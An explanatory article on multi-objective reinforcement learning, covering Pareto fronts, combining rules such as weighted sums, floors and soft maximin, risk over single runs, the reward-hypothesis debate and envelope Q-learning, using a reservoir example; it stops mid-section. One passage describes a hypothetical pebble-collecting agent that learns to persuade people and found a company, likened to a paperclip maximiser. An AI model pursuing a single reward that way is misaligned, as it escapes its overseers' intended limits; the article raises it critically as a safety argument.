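# Multi-objective reinforcement learning with stated and learned human preferences for critical decisions

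## Reinforcement learning with several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make a series of decisions that serve several goals at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the program to maximise one number, but many real decisions have no single number to maximise. A dam operator has to prevent flooding in the valley and keep farms supplied in a dry summer, and a doctor wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. The subject covers both how to train a program on several scores and how to find out what trade-off between those scores people want.

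### States, actions and returns

The basic vocabulary comes from the single-objective case. An *agent* (the program) acts in an environment, step by step. At each step the environment is in some *state*, which for a dam might be the volume of water behind it. The agent takes an *action*, such as releasing a certain amount, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The agent then receives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

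$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. The value of a policy is its expected return from the start, which is a single number, so any two policies can be ranked. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, start from a standard theorem that some best policy always exists that picks one fixed action per state, without randomness and regardless of the time step. Both the ranking and the theorem can fail when a second objective is added.

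A *multi-objective* Markov decision process differs in one respect only. The reward is a vector, with one number per objective, so that for $d$ objectives the environment returns $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, \dots, r_d)$ at each step. An objective is one quantity the agent should do well on, such as flood safety. The sums work as before, component by component, and the value of a policy becomes a vector too:

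$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector at step $t$. One policy may now have a higher value on flood safety but a lower value on water supply than another, and the two value vectors alone do not determine which policy is better.

### Four plans for a reservoir

Suppose a reservoir has four possible operating plans, each scored out of 100 on flood safety and on water supply. The scores are invented for illustration.

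| Plan | Flood safety | Water supply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 |
| B | 55 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 95 |
| D | 50 | 45 |

Plan A keeps the lake low, which leaves room for storm water but little water for the fields. Plan C keeps the lake full, and plans B and D fall in between.

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates D because it scores 55 against 50 on flood safety and 50 against 45 on supply. Someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick D. Compared with A, B scores 40 points lower on flood safety and 30 higher on supply. Compared with C, it scores 35 higher on flood safety and 45 lower on supply, so neither plan dominates B. No plan dominates A or C either, because A has the highest score for flood safety and C has the highest for supply. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies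 that no other policy dominates, in this case A, B and C.

Choosing one of the three plans requires information that is not in the table. This is usually a set of *weights*, non-negative numbers that sum to one and determine how much each objective counts in a weighted sum. If $w$ is the weight on flood safety, a plan scores $w$ times its flood safety plus $(1-w)$ times its water supply. At $w = 0.7$, plan A scores 72.5, B scores 53.5 and C scores 42.5. At $w = 0.3$, plan C scores highest, with 72.5. The *convex coverage set* contains the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights (where several tie, one is enough). In the example, it contains A, which is best when $w > 0.5$, and C, which is best when $w < 0.5$. It excludes B because at every $w$ either A or C scores higher than B.

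Suppose the right weight on flood safety is 0.55, but someone estimates it at 0.45. The estimate leads to plan C instead of plan A. Under the right weights, the weighted sum falls only from 61.25 to 53.75, but flood safety falls from 95 to 20.

B's place on the front also assumes that the operator must adopt one plan and keep to it. Roijers and colleagues point out that a mixture of policies can dominate a policy that looked undominated. Choosing between A and C by a fair coin toss averages 57.5 on both objectives, which beats B's (55, 50). Alternating over time can have the same effect. In an example they adapt from earlier work, three actions pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and a policy that alternates between the first two dominates one that always takes the third, provided $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Whether to allow such policies is partly an ethical question. Roijers and colleagues doubt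 that a clinic should choose a patient's treatment by coin toss, and the same objection applies to a dam policy that includes some chance of emptying the lake onto the town below.

### Why keep the scores apart

The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. On this view, a dam agent can do without the reward vector if it has a good formula that combines a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for electricity and a smaller penalty for every day the farms are short of water. The engineer trains the agent, checks its behaviour, changes the numbers and trains it again.

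Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to most of this workflow. The engineer sees results only for the formulas he or she tried, so an acceptable result may be far from the best one. Doubling the reward for electricity does not necessarily double the electricity produced. A programmer ends up making choices that belong to a government. A single score also makes decisions hard to explain afterwards. If a household robot breaks a vase, the score might show that swerving would have lowered it by 3.451 points, while separate scores could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percent.

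As evidence, they cite two studies on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining the two objectives and found policies that did better. This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one device, and a second team that has the first team's results has an advantage whatever method it uses.

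Roijers and colleagues accept that several objectives can often be converted to one number in principle. If a new train line spoils a view, for example, the fall in local house prices gives the loss a monetary value. But they argue that fixing weights in advance forces people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. This is the better argument, since it holds even if Sutton is right. They also point out that if the rule for combining the objectives is not a weighted sum, the combined rewards may no longer add up over time, and the standard training methods depend on that addition.

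Weng (2017) notes in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* that when the scores are kept separate, the number of Pareto-optimal solutions can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, so in practice one often approximates the Pareto front.

### Starting from the person's utility

Much of the older literature took the Pareto front as the answer by definition. Roijers and colleagues call this the axiomatic approach and prefer a *utility-based approach*. Its premise is that somebody will select one policy before anything runs, and that doing so combines the vector of scores into a single judgement, even if only in that person's head. The function that combines the scores is the *combining rule* (the literature calls it a scalarisation function or utility function). If so, it makes sense to start from whatever is known about the rule and work out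 which policies the training has to deliver.

Hayes and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. The designer first collects everything already known about the user's preferences and decides which policies are admissible, including whether they may involve randomness. These two steps determine what would count as a solution. The designer then picks an algorithm that produces it and, if the solution consists of several policies, designs a way for the user to choose among them.

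The derivation can save a lot of work. The convex coverage set is enough if the rule is a weighted sum with unknown weights. It is also enough if the rule is only known to prefer more of each objective to less and mixtures are allowed, because every mixture worth having can be built from policies in the set. The whole Pareto front is needed only when the rule may be something other than a weighted sum, several policies are wanted and mixtures are not allowed. The reservoir with its four fixed plans is such a case, so B has to stay on the list.

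We also need to know whether the rule applies to average returns or to single runs. A commuter with a relaxed employer can be late on some days if the average is acceptable, but one who pays a fine for each late arrival needs every trip to go well. Hayes and colleagues therefore distinguish the utility of average returns from the average utility of single runs. The two agree for weighted sums but can differ widely for other rules. Suppose the rule is "take the worse of the two scores" and each plan delivers its scores exactly. The coin toss between A and C then rates 57.5 on its averages, ahead of B's 50. But the worse score is 20 whichever plan the toss picks, so the toss rates 20 by single runs and B wins. Single runs matter to the people who live below the dam because they will experience only one outcome.

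The premise assumes that a person can rank any two options, at least when forced to choose, and this is open to dispute. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted this assumption, although their utility theory is the source of it. When speed conflicts with safety, a careful expert may decline to call either option better, and Drago and colleagues treat that answer as information about where the conflict lies. A defender of the utility-based approach can point out that the dam will follow some plan next year regardless, but a forced choice is weak evidence that the person has a settled ranking.

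### When the preferences become known

How much training must produce depends largely on when the preferences become known. Roijers and colleagues described the basic cases, and Hayes and colleagues extended the list.

In the simplest case, the decision-maker (the person or body whose preferences the system should follow) can state those preferences before training. If they are expressed as a weighted sum, the designer multiplies each component of the reward vector by its weight and adds the results, which turns the task into an ordinary single-objective problem. With any other rule for combining the objectives, one policy is still enough, but finding it may take special methods.

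Often the preferences are unknown until after planning. Roijers and colleagues imagine a transport agency that wants short journeys and low pollution, and must buy pollution credits on a market. The price of credits changes daily and a new plan takes too long to compute, so the agency prepares a set of policies that includes the best one for any price, and looks up the right one on the day. In a variant of this case, nobody ever states the preferences as a formula, and a committee chooses directly from the set of policies. Hayes and colleagues place reservoir management here, because the many interest groups around a lake are unlikely to agree beforehand on numbers for their preferences, but a council can still vote on a plan.

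They also built a toy version of such a dam, with one number for the stored water, one for the release at each step, and too little inflow on average to meet demand. An evolutionary method designed to find varied trade-offs needed a single training run, after which 48 of its 50 sampled policies came reasonably close to the best trade-offs it had found. They also ran a comparable single-objective method 30 times with randomly drawn weights, and most of those runs gave nearly the same outcome even though the weights were spread evenly. The size of the gap between the methods means little, because this was one small simulation with the same settings for both, but anyone who hopes to map a front by trying a few weights could run into the same problem.

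A third possibility is to elicit preferences during training. A traveller can easily name a budget and an arrival time but finds comfort hard to quantify, so the system shows candidate routes as it discovers them and the traveller ranks them. In the general loop Weng describes, the system shows the expert some solutions or asks a question, uses the answer to narrow the search, and stops when the expert is satisfied or only one solution is left. The person answers with some idea of what is achievable, and training need not cover parts of the front that nobody wants.

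Finally, preferences can change. A navy may wait more than ten years for a submarine, and the government and its priorities may change several times before it arrives. An agent trained for one set of priorities has to relearn after each change and performs poorly while it does. Preparing a set of policies in advance avoids this period of poor performance. Sometimes a review also changes the list of objectives. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traffic controller with one pollution score for a whole district. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, and the planners realise that they need a separate score for schools and hospitals.

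### From measurements to the operator

A complete system passes information along a chain, which for the reservoir looks like this:

1. Instruments or a simulator measure the objectives and supply the vector reward, one number for flood safety and one for water supply.
2. The decision-maker, perhaps a water authority, has preferences between the two, often without ever having put them into figures.
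3. A *preference module* estimates the trade-off from evidence such as past behaviour or *comparisons*, in which a person says which of two shown behaviours is better. It commonly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, where the chance of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in score.
4. The combining rule takes the scores and the estimated trade-off and produces one ranking.
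5. The trained policy acts on that ranking. It may be one policy out of a stored set, or a *preference-conditioned policy*, a single policy that takes the weights as an input and changes its behaviour with them.
6. The operator watches the result, and accepts it, asks for a different trade-off or takes over.

The operator at the last step and the decision-maker at the second may be different people. Errors also carry over from one step to the next, and not all of them concern preferences. Hayes and colleagues warn that the scores attached to learned policies are estimates, which are noisy and sometimes systematically biased. An operator who relies on wrong scores may pass over the best policy and also get different results from those the scores predicted. Hayes and colleagues recommend a separate, thorough evaluation of every policy before anyone chooses.

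### What can be missing

Sometimes the authority can measure flood safety and water supply well but cannot say how much each should count. The preference module then only has to learn the weights, which means finding a single number, $w$, for two objectives and $d - 1$ numbers for $d$ objectives. A few well-chosen questions may narrow these down considerably.

The gap is much wider when people recognise good performance but nobody can write down a formula for the objectives. The module must then learn a score for every state and action. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, give the example of a robot that handles objects. Any worker can tell whether it put the part in the right place, but only an expert can judge the stability of its grip or the long-term wear. Their system learns a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons, trains a set of policies on those models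 and leaves the final choice to the people concerned. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds an explicit model of several rewards from preference data.

Drago and colleagues sort these methods by what they require of people. In some, the person is told which weighting to judge by. In others, the person judges one objective at a time. In a third group, the person is assumed to apply fixed but unknown weights. Drago and colleagues ask for less, letting the person call either option better or call the two equivalent or incomparable. They still assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are and has told the expert what they are. None of these methods can account for an objective that nobody has thought of, such as clean air around the school, until someone notices the harm.

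The limits can be missing as well. A *hard limit* is a bound on one objective that must hold however large the gains on the others. Roijers and colleagues stress that it is not just another objective, because any policy that breaks a limit ranks below every policy that meets them all, however well it scores elsewhere. Suppose the authority favours water supply and puts a weight of only $w = 0.2$ on flood safety. Plan C wins with 80 points, B gets 51 and A gets 35. If flood safety must also not fall below 50, C is ruled out and B comes first, although no weights could select B without that limit. A preference module that learns only weights would therefore never select B, however many questions it asked.

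## Turning stated preferences into a choice

A water authority choosing among the reservoir plans will usually state its preferences in words rather than as a formula. It might say that safety counts for 60 per cent, that safety must reach at least 50, or that it wants to get as close as possible to 95 on both scores. Each statement implies a different rule for combining the scores, and the best plan depends on which rule is used.

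| What the authority says | Combining rule | Plan it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety counts for 60%, supply for 40% | Weighted sum | A |
| Safety first, supply only to break ties | Strict lexicographic order | A |
| Safety must reach 50, then as much water as possible | Thresholded lexicographic order | B |
| As near as possible to 95 on both | Chebyshev distance | B |
| A shortfall hurts more than a gain helps | Soft maximin | B |

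In the formulas below, $V_1$ is a plan's score for flood safety and $V_2$ its score for water supply.

### Weights

The weighted sum is the simplest rule and by far the most common:

$$u(\mathbf{V}) = w V_1 + (1-w) V_2$$

With the scores from the reservoir table, plan A comes to $20 + 75w$, plan B to $50 + 5w$ and plan C to $95 - 75w$. B beats A only when $w$ is below 3/7 (about 0.43) and beats C only when $w$ is above 9/16 (about 0.56), so no weight puts B first. B gets closest at $w = 0.5$, where it scores 52.5 and the other two score 57.5.

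A graph with safety on one axis and supply on the other shows why. The two scores add up to 115 everywhere on the straight line from A to C, but B's add up to only 105, so B lies below the line. Choosing weights means choosing a direction on the graph and taking the plan that lies farthest that way. Because B is below the line, A or C is always farther. An engineer who searches by adjusting the weight will therefore see the choice jump from C to A at $w = 0.5$ and will never see B chosen.

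The effect of a weight also depends on the units. At $w = 0.6$, plan A wins with 65 points, ahead of B with 53 and C with 50. Suppose someone reports water supply out of 200 instead of 100, which doubles every supply score. A and B then both get 73 and C wins with 88, although the plans and the stated preference are the same. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 make one point of safety worth one and a half points of supply, and on the new scale each supply point stands for half as much water. The authority's 0.6 now has the same effect as a weight of 0.43 on the old scale.

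It makes little sense to ask people how important safety is, in per cent, without showing them the scale for each objective. It is better to ask how much water they would give up for ten more points of safety. Hayes and colleagues recommend the weighted sum when the objectives are goods that must be bought or sold on an open market, because the exchange rate can then be taken from prices, but a flooded valley has no market price.

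### Priorities and floors

Some people refuse to name an exchange rate and give an order of priority instead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define the strict version, the *lexicographic order*, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. A plan $\mathbf{V}$ ranks above $\mathbf{V}'$ if

$$V_1 > V_1' \quad \text{or} \quad (V_1 = V_1' \ \text{and} \ V_2 > V_2')$$

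Lexicographic ordering picks A if safety comes first and C if supply comes first. The second objective matters only when two plans tie exactly on the first. With safety first, a plan that scored 95.1 on safety and zero on supply would beat A. Estimated scores almost never tie, so water supply would almost never affect the authority's choice, and few people who say "safety first" can mean that.

They usually have a minimum level of safety in mind. The *thresholded lexicographic order* ignores any safety above some level $c$. It compares plans on $\min(V_1, c)$ first and uses $V_2$ to break ties. With $c = 50$, plans A, B and D all get 50 and C gets 20. B has the most water of the three tied plans, so it wins. Rescaling the supply score doesn't change the choice, because the rule never adds that score to the safety score.

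The drawback is that the chosen plan changes abruptly at certain values of $c$. For any floor above 20 and up to 55, the best plan is B. At 56, only A qualifies, so requiring one more point of safety reduces the farms' supply by 30 points. Someone who names a round number such as 50 or 60 is unlikely to know whether it is above or below such a change, and should see the best plans for slightly higher and lower floors before settling on a floor.

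Floors on every objective are harder to combine. Skalse and Abate define one rule that counts how many floors a plan meets. If the authority wants at least 50 on both scores, B meets both floors and the other plans meet one each. If it raises the supply floor to 60, every plan meets exactly one floor and all four tie, even though B misses the supply floor by 10 points and A by 40.

A floor of this kind is also softer than a hard limit. If no plan reaches the floor, the thresholded order still picks the plan that comes nearest, while a hard limit would rule out every plan.

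### Reference points

An authority may instead describe the result it would like, say 95 on both scores, and ask for the nearest thing available. One common measure of nearness is the *Chebyshev distance*, the largest weighted shortfall from the reference point $\mathbf{z}$:

$$d(\mathbf{V}) = \max_i \, w_i (z_i - V_i)$$

The rule picks the plan with the smallest $d$. Equal weights can be left out. The larger shortfall is then 75 for A (on supply), 75 for C (on safety), 50 for D and 45 for B, so the rule picks B. With unequal weights, it can pick any of the three plans on the front. It picks C when the weight on safety is below 0.375, A when that weight is above about 0.65, and B in between.

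At a weight of 0.6, then, the Chebyshev rule picks B and the weighted sum picks A. The weight means something different in each formula, so nobody should elicit weights for one rule and use them in the other.

If both objectives have the same target and equal weights, the rule reduces to *max-min*, which ranks each plan by its worse score. B gets 50, D gets 45, and A and C get 20. Max-min ignores everything except the worst score, so a plan with 90 on safety and 50 on supply would only tie with B. A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the weighted sum, which breaks such ties in favour of the better plan. Units matter here too, because the rule compares the two scores directly; if the supply scores were multiplied by five, max-min would pick A.

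### Soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, looked for a rule between max-min and the weighted sum. They wanted heavy losses on any objective to dominate the decision, while gains would still count for something. Their rules pass each score through a curve and add the results. The most successful curve is logarithmic above zero and exponential below it:

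$$g(\mathbf{X}) = \sum_i f(X_i), \qquad f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To apply the curve to the reservoir, someone has to decide which score counts as zero, meaning neither a gain nor a loss. If 50 points is zero and 20 points is one unit, Plan A gets 2.25 on safety and −1.5 on supply. The curve turns the gain into 1.18 and the loss into −3.48, for a total of −2.30. C gets the same total, B gets 0.22 and D gets −0.28. B therefore ranks first and D second, ahead of the two extreme plans, A and C.

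The choice of zero and unit can determine which option ranks first. Suppose the authority enters the scores as fractions, with zero at the bottom of the scale, so that A scores 0.95 and 0.20. All the scores are now small gains, where the logarithm is nearly straight, so the rule behaves much like a weighted sum. A and C then tie for first at 0.850, just ahead of B at 0.844. Smith and colleagues designed the curve for scores mostly between −3 and 3, and they propose a scaling constant for each objective as future work.

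### Bottles, boxes and doors

The main alternative in their experiments was a thresholded rule from earlier work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. This rule first reduces the agent's side effects to an acceptable level and only then lets the agent pursue its task.

The BreakableBottles task separated the two rules most clearly. An agent has to carry two bottles from one end of a five-square corridor to the other. It can take both at once, but then it has a 10 per cent chance on each square of dropping one, and a dropped bottle breaks for good. The agent's first objective gives 25 points per delivery and subtracts one point per time step, and its second subtracts a point while a bottle lies on the floor. The experimenters also kept a score, hidden from the agent, that subtracted 50 points for every bottle on the floor at the end. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran another 100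 without learning, and the team repeated this 100 times.

During learning, soft maximin averaged 6.54 on the hidden score, the thresholded rule 1.81 and an equally weighted sum 1.48. After learning, soft maximin and the thresholded rule both scored 36.00, which is consistent with an agent making two trips and carrying one bottle each time. The weighted sum scored 27.42.

The two rules therefore ended up equally good, but they differed during learning. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to stalling under the thresholded rule. An agent that is still experimenting sometimes picks up both bottles. Every action that would finish the task then carries too high a risk of breakage to meet the threshold, and the rule gives no credit for finishing unless the threshold is met, so the agent stalls. In some repetitions, its deliveries stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up only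 around episode 4,000. Soft maximin always gives deliveries some credit, which keeps the agent moving.

To test this explanation, the team rounded the scores before applying the curve, which turns its smooth slope into steps. When they rounded the side-effect score to the nearest 100, soft maximin's average during learning fell to 1.39, below that of the thresholded rule. Rounding the delivery score just as coarsely lowered the average to −40.38. This is decent evidence that the curve helped because it was smooth.

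On a second task, Sokoban, soft maximin failed. The agent has to get past a box, and it can shove the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a few more steps and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. The thresholded rule learned the careful route and scored 40.00 after training, against 4.36 for soft maximin. When the team multiplied the side-effect penalty by ten, soft maximin also scored 40.00. It had failed because of the penalty's original scale, and the thresholded rule had the advantage of a threshold tuned to that scale. On the other two tasks, opening doors and carrying unbreakable bottles, the rules did about equally well after training.

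Smith and colleagues expected soft maximin to handle rescaled penalties better, but report that it did not. With side-effect penalties 100 times larger in BreakableBottles, soft maximin fell to −3.49 during learning, while the plain weighted sum scored 6.05.

The shape of the curve above zero also matters, because a rule that only protects against losses will pass up gains that require little sacrifice. Another experiment compared soft maximin with an older rule whose curve levels off completely for gains. Each agent had to keep itself supplied with food and drink and could also collect gold. When a visit to the gold square yielded 16 times as much gold as a visit to the food square yielded food, the soft maximin agent spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps on the gold square, and the other agent spent 40. The soft maximin agent gave up only a little food and drink for the gold.

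They have reasons beyond the scores for favoring gradual trade-offs. Often nobody can name the right threshold in advance, especially for dozens of objectives. Most people's concern for safety also fades gradually as things get safer, whereas a threshold drops it from full priority to none at a single point. And if the agent has to learn in the real world, making fewer mistakes while learning means less damage.

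The last point matters little for a reservoir, because any sensible operator would train the agent in a simulator rather than risk flooding a real valley. Only the final policy counts there, and on that measure the thresholded rule was never clearly worse at the original settings. Smith and colleagues concede that a threshold is probably best when safety must reach a minimum and performance is optional. Their objection about unknown thresholds is stronger, although their own rule needs a zero point and a scale that are no easier to specify. They also suggest a remedy for paralysis that does not depend on either rule. The agent would ask a person whenever the cautious rule rules out an action that a weighted sum would favour and no other usable plan remains.

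### Averages and single runs

Under max-min, the coin toss between A and C beats plan B on average scores and loses to it on single runs. Floors and soft maximin leave the same question open. With $\mathbf{R}$ for the vector of returns from one run, the two readings of a rule are

$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})]$$

The literature calls the first the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return.

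The coin toss can also meet a safety floor if the floor applies only to the average. Its safety score averages 57.5, above a floor of 50, and it supplies more water than B. But in half of all runs, the people below the dam get a safety score of 20.

This problem can arise without a coin toss, because the weather is also random. Suppose plan B's 55 for safety is an average of nine years at 60 and one at 10, while plan D scores exactly 50 on safety and 45 on supply every year. On averages, B dominates D. But if a flood can wash away a village in any year that scores below 50 on safety, D is the better plan. The usual first step of discarding dominated plans would have removed D, because it compares only averages. When Hayes and colleagues wrote their guide, nobody had yet worked out which set of policies to keep when single runs matter.

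One solution is to show the decision-maker the risk as a separate score. Roijers and colleagues describe an argument that decisions under uncertainty have several objectives even when profit is the only reward, because the variance of the profit matters as well as its mean. The authority's table would then have a third column, perhaps showing the chance of a year below 50.

The alternative is to build the caution into the rule. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests this in a small simulated world where an agent fetches two resources, tries to avoid enemies, and sometimes slips sideways. The planner used a risk measure in which a higher parameter $\beta$ gives bad outcomes more influence. At a low $\beta$, the average result was close to the best possible, but some runs ended in the worst outcome, with an enemy defeating the agent. At the highest setting, $\beta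 = 8$, this never happened, but 82 per cent of the time the agent came back with nothing or with only the second resource. Similarly, a reservoir operator who set such a parameter too high would keep the lake nearly empty all the time.

Rules for single runs are also harder to train with. Standard methods rely on the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a situation into the immediate reward and the value of what follows, so the agent can choose an action without a record of its past rewards. Under max-min, the best action can depend on those rewards. With the same lake at the same water level, an agent that has collected three points for safety and one for supply should pursue supply next, while an agent with one for safety and three for supply should pursue safety. The state therefore has to include a record of past rewards, which grows with every objective added.

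### Is one reward enough?

These difficulties bear on the reward hypothesis, the claim that a single reward signal can capture any goal. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) took the idea further in *Reward is enough*, proposing that reward maximisation is sufficient to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. They held that a single number can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. In their view, multi-objective methods solve special cases that a solution to the general problem would also cover.

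Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reversed the last point in *Scalar reward is not enough*. A single reward is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also handle single rewards, but not the reverse. They accept that weighted combinations fit into one number, but such combinations can never reach a plan in a dent of the front, such as B. An agent that learns each component separately can also adapt almost at once when priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the combined number lacks the information to do so.

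They add that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. This is true when scores vary continuously, because every level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line to fit the different amounts of water, and there are more levels of safety than separate stretches. This matters less for a short list of plans. For example, a weight of 0.99 on safety puts the four reservoir plans in exactly the lexicographic order.

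Part of the reply concerns safety. Silver and colleagues illustrate how intelligence could grow from a simple reward with an agent that gets a point for every round pebble and, to collect more, learns to use tools, persuade people and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. They argue that a single reward greatly raises the risk of harm, and that designers get more predictable behaviour by specifying several objectives than by combining them into one number. An agent with separate objectives could also detect when it is too unsure which trade-off people want, and then hand the decision back to them or shut down safely. Vamplew and colleagues admit that none of this guarantees control over a system much cleverer than its overseers. A second objective would not by itself make the pebble collector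 safe, since the designer can get that one wrong too.

More precise answers come from work on which preferences a *Markovian* reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) starts from the conditions under which von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person's choices amount to maximising an expected utility. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a Markovian reward can represent the person's preferences exactly when they meet these conditions and one more. The hypothesis then holds for anyone who meets all the conditions, and the remaining dispute is whether reasonable people do.

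In the reservoir example, max-min on averages violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which implies that someone who prefers B to both A and C must also prefer B to a coin toss between A and C. Max-min rates B at 50 and A and C at 20 each, but it rates the toss at 57.5. No single reward can produce that ranking, because the expected reward from the toss is always halfway between the expected rewards of its two outcomes and so cannot exceed both.

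Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a rule ranks policies by their average scores on several objectives, and a single Markovian reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No single Markovian reward can therefore reproduce strict priority, floors or max-min, except in trivial cases such as when every policy already meets the floor. They also consider caution about the outcome of a single run. Most people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by passing the total through a curve that flattens out. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of 0.5 or more, no second Markovian reward can have totals that follow such a curve, because the only possible changes are to the unit and zero point.

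Both theorems assume that a reward expresses a preference only if it ranks every policy correctly, including the bad ones. If the reward only has to put the right policy first, a Markovian reward exists for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state. An engineer could make plan B optimal by giving a point for every release that matches it, but this helps only if the engineer already knows that B is the right choice. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also order the imperfect policies that it does find. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) confirms that some tasks have no suitable reward, but gives efficient algorithms that check whether a given task has one and construct it if so. These results cover finite environments that the designer knows precisely.

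The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest, because much depends on what the state contains. If it includes a running record of every objective, the designer can give the agent a single reward at the end of each run, calculated by applying the combining rule to the totals. This single number is enough for any rule that scores individual runs, including a risk-averse one, and to that extent Silver and colleagues are right. Skalse and Abate allow for a case like this, where the environment branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, but object that building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward may not carry over to another. Vamplew and colleagues are right about max-min and a floor on averages, where the record doesn't help because the coin-toss argument applies to any reward.

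Skalse and Abate also describe instructions about what the agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to the starting state. For a dam, the instruction might be never to let the lake get so full that the gates could not lower it before a storm arrived. In any one environment, a designer could list the dangerous water levels and penalise them. But no ordinary reward expresses the instruction across all environments, so the list could become wrong if a gate were widened or a channel silted up.

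The other rules are still usable. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for priorities and for floors, and sketch a method for any smooth combining rule. The method improves the policy in small steps. At each step, it resets each objective's weight according to how much a small increase in that objective would raise the combined score. With a soft version of max-min, most of the weight goes to whichever objective is currently doing worst.

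The theorems pose more of a problem for a preference module. As Skalse and Abate note, most methods that learn a reward from people fit a single Markovian reward. If the person's trade-off concerns averages, fitting such a reward amounts to assuming that the trade-off is a weighted sum.

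## Training an agent for many trade-offs

Most methods that train an agent on several objectives also assume a weighted sum. Training happens before the decision-maker chooses the weights, and the goal is to have a good policy for whatever weights they choose. An engineer can train a separate policy for each weighting, train a population of policies together, or train a single policy that takes the weights as an input.

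### Three designs

Training a separate policy for each weighting needs no new algorithm, but it does need a new training run each time. Steps of 0.1 give 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. Every run starts from scratch, although the best policies for similar weights often have a lot in common. Many evenly spaced weights can also produce nearly the same outcome, as in the toy dam example from Hayes and colleagues.

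A population method trains many policies side by side and focuses training where it helps most. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) describes one called PGMORL. It starts with several policies, each paired with one of a set of evenly spread weightings. After a warm-up, a prediction model uses past results to estimate which pairings of policy and weighting would improve the Pareto front most. PGMORL trains those pairings for a while, stores every undominated policy in an archive, and repeats. MORL/D (Felten et al., 2024) splits the task into single-objective problems (the D stands for decomposition). *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung et al., 2026) classes MORL/D with the methods that learn a set of policies. LEMUR uses MORL/D to train on its teachers' preferences.

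The third design, the preference-conditioned policy, is a single neural network that takes preference weights as input. During training, the program typically draws new random preference weights for each episode. Afterwards, an operator or a module that infers changing preferences during operation can change these weights without retraining the network. Learning under one weighting can help with another, but different weightings can also require conflicting changes to the network. *COLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the large amounts of experience that current methods need to such conflicts and to poor sharing of knowledge.

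### Envelope Q-learning

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, a good example of how to train a preference-conditioned policy. Envelope Q-learning extends *Q-learning*, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. After each step, the agent moves the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

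Yang and colleagues replace the single estimate with a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$, which has one number per objective and depends on the weights $\mathbf{w}$. To act, the agent multiplies each vector by the current weights and takes the action with the highest total. To learn, it moves its estimate towards the target

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}')$$

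where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum runs over actions and also over other weightings $\mathbf{w}'$, but the current weights $\mathbf{w}$ always do the judging.

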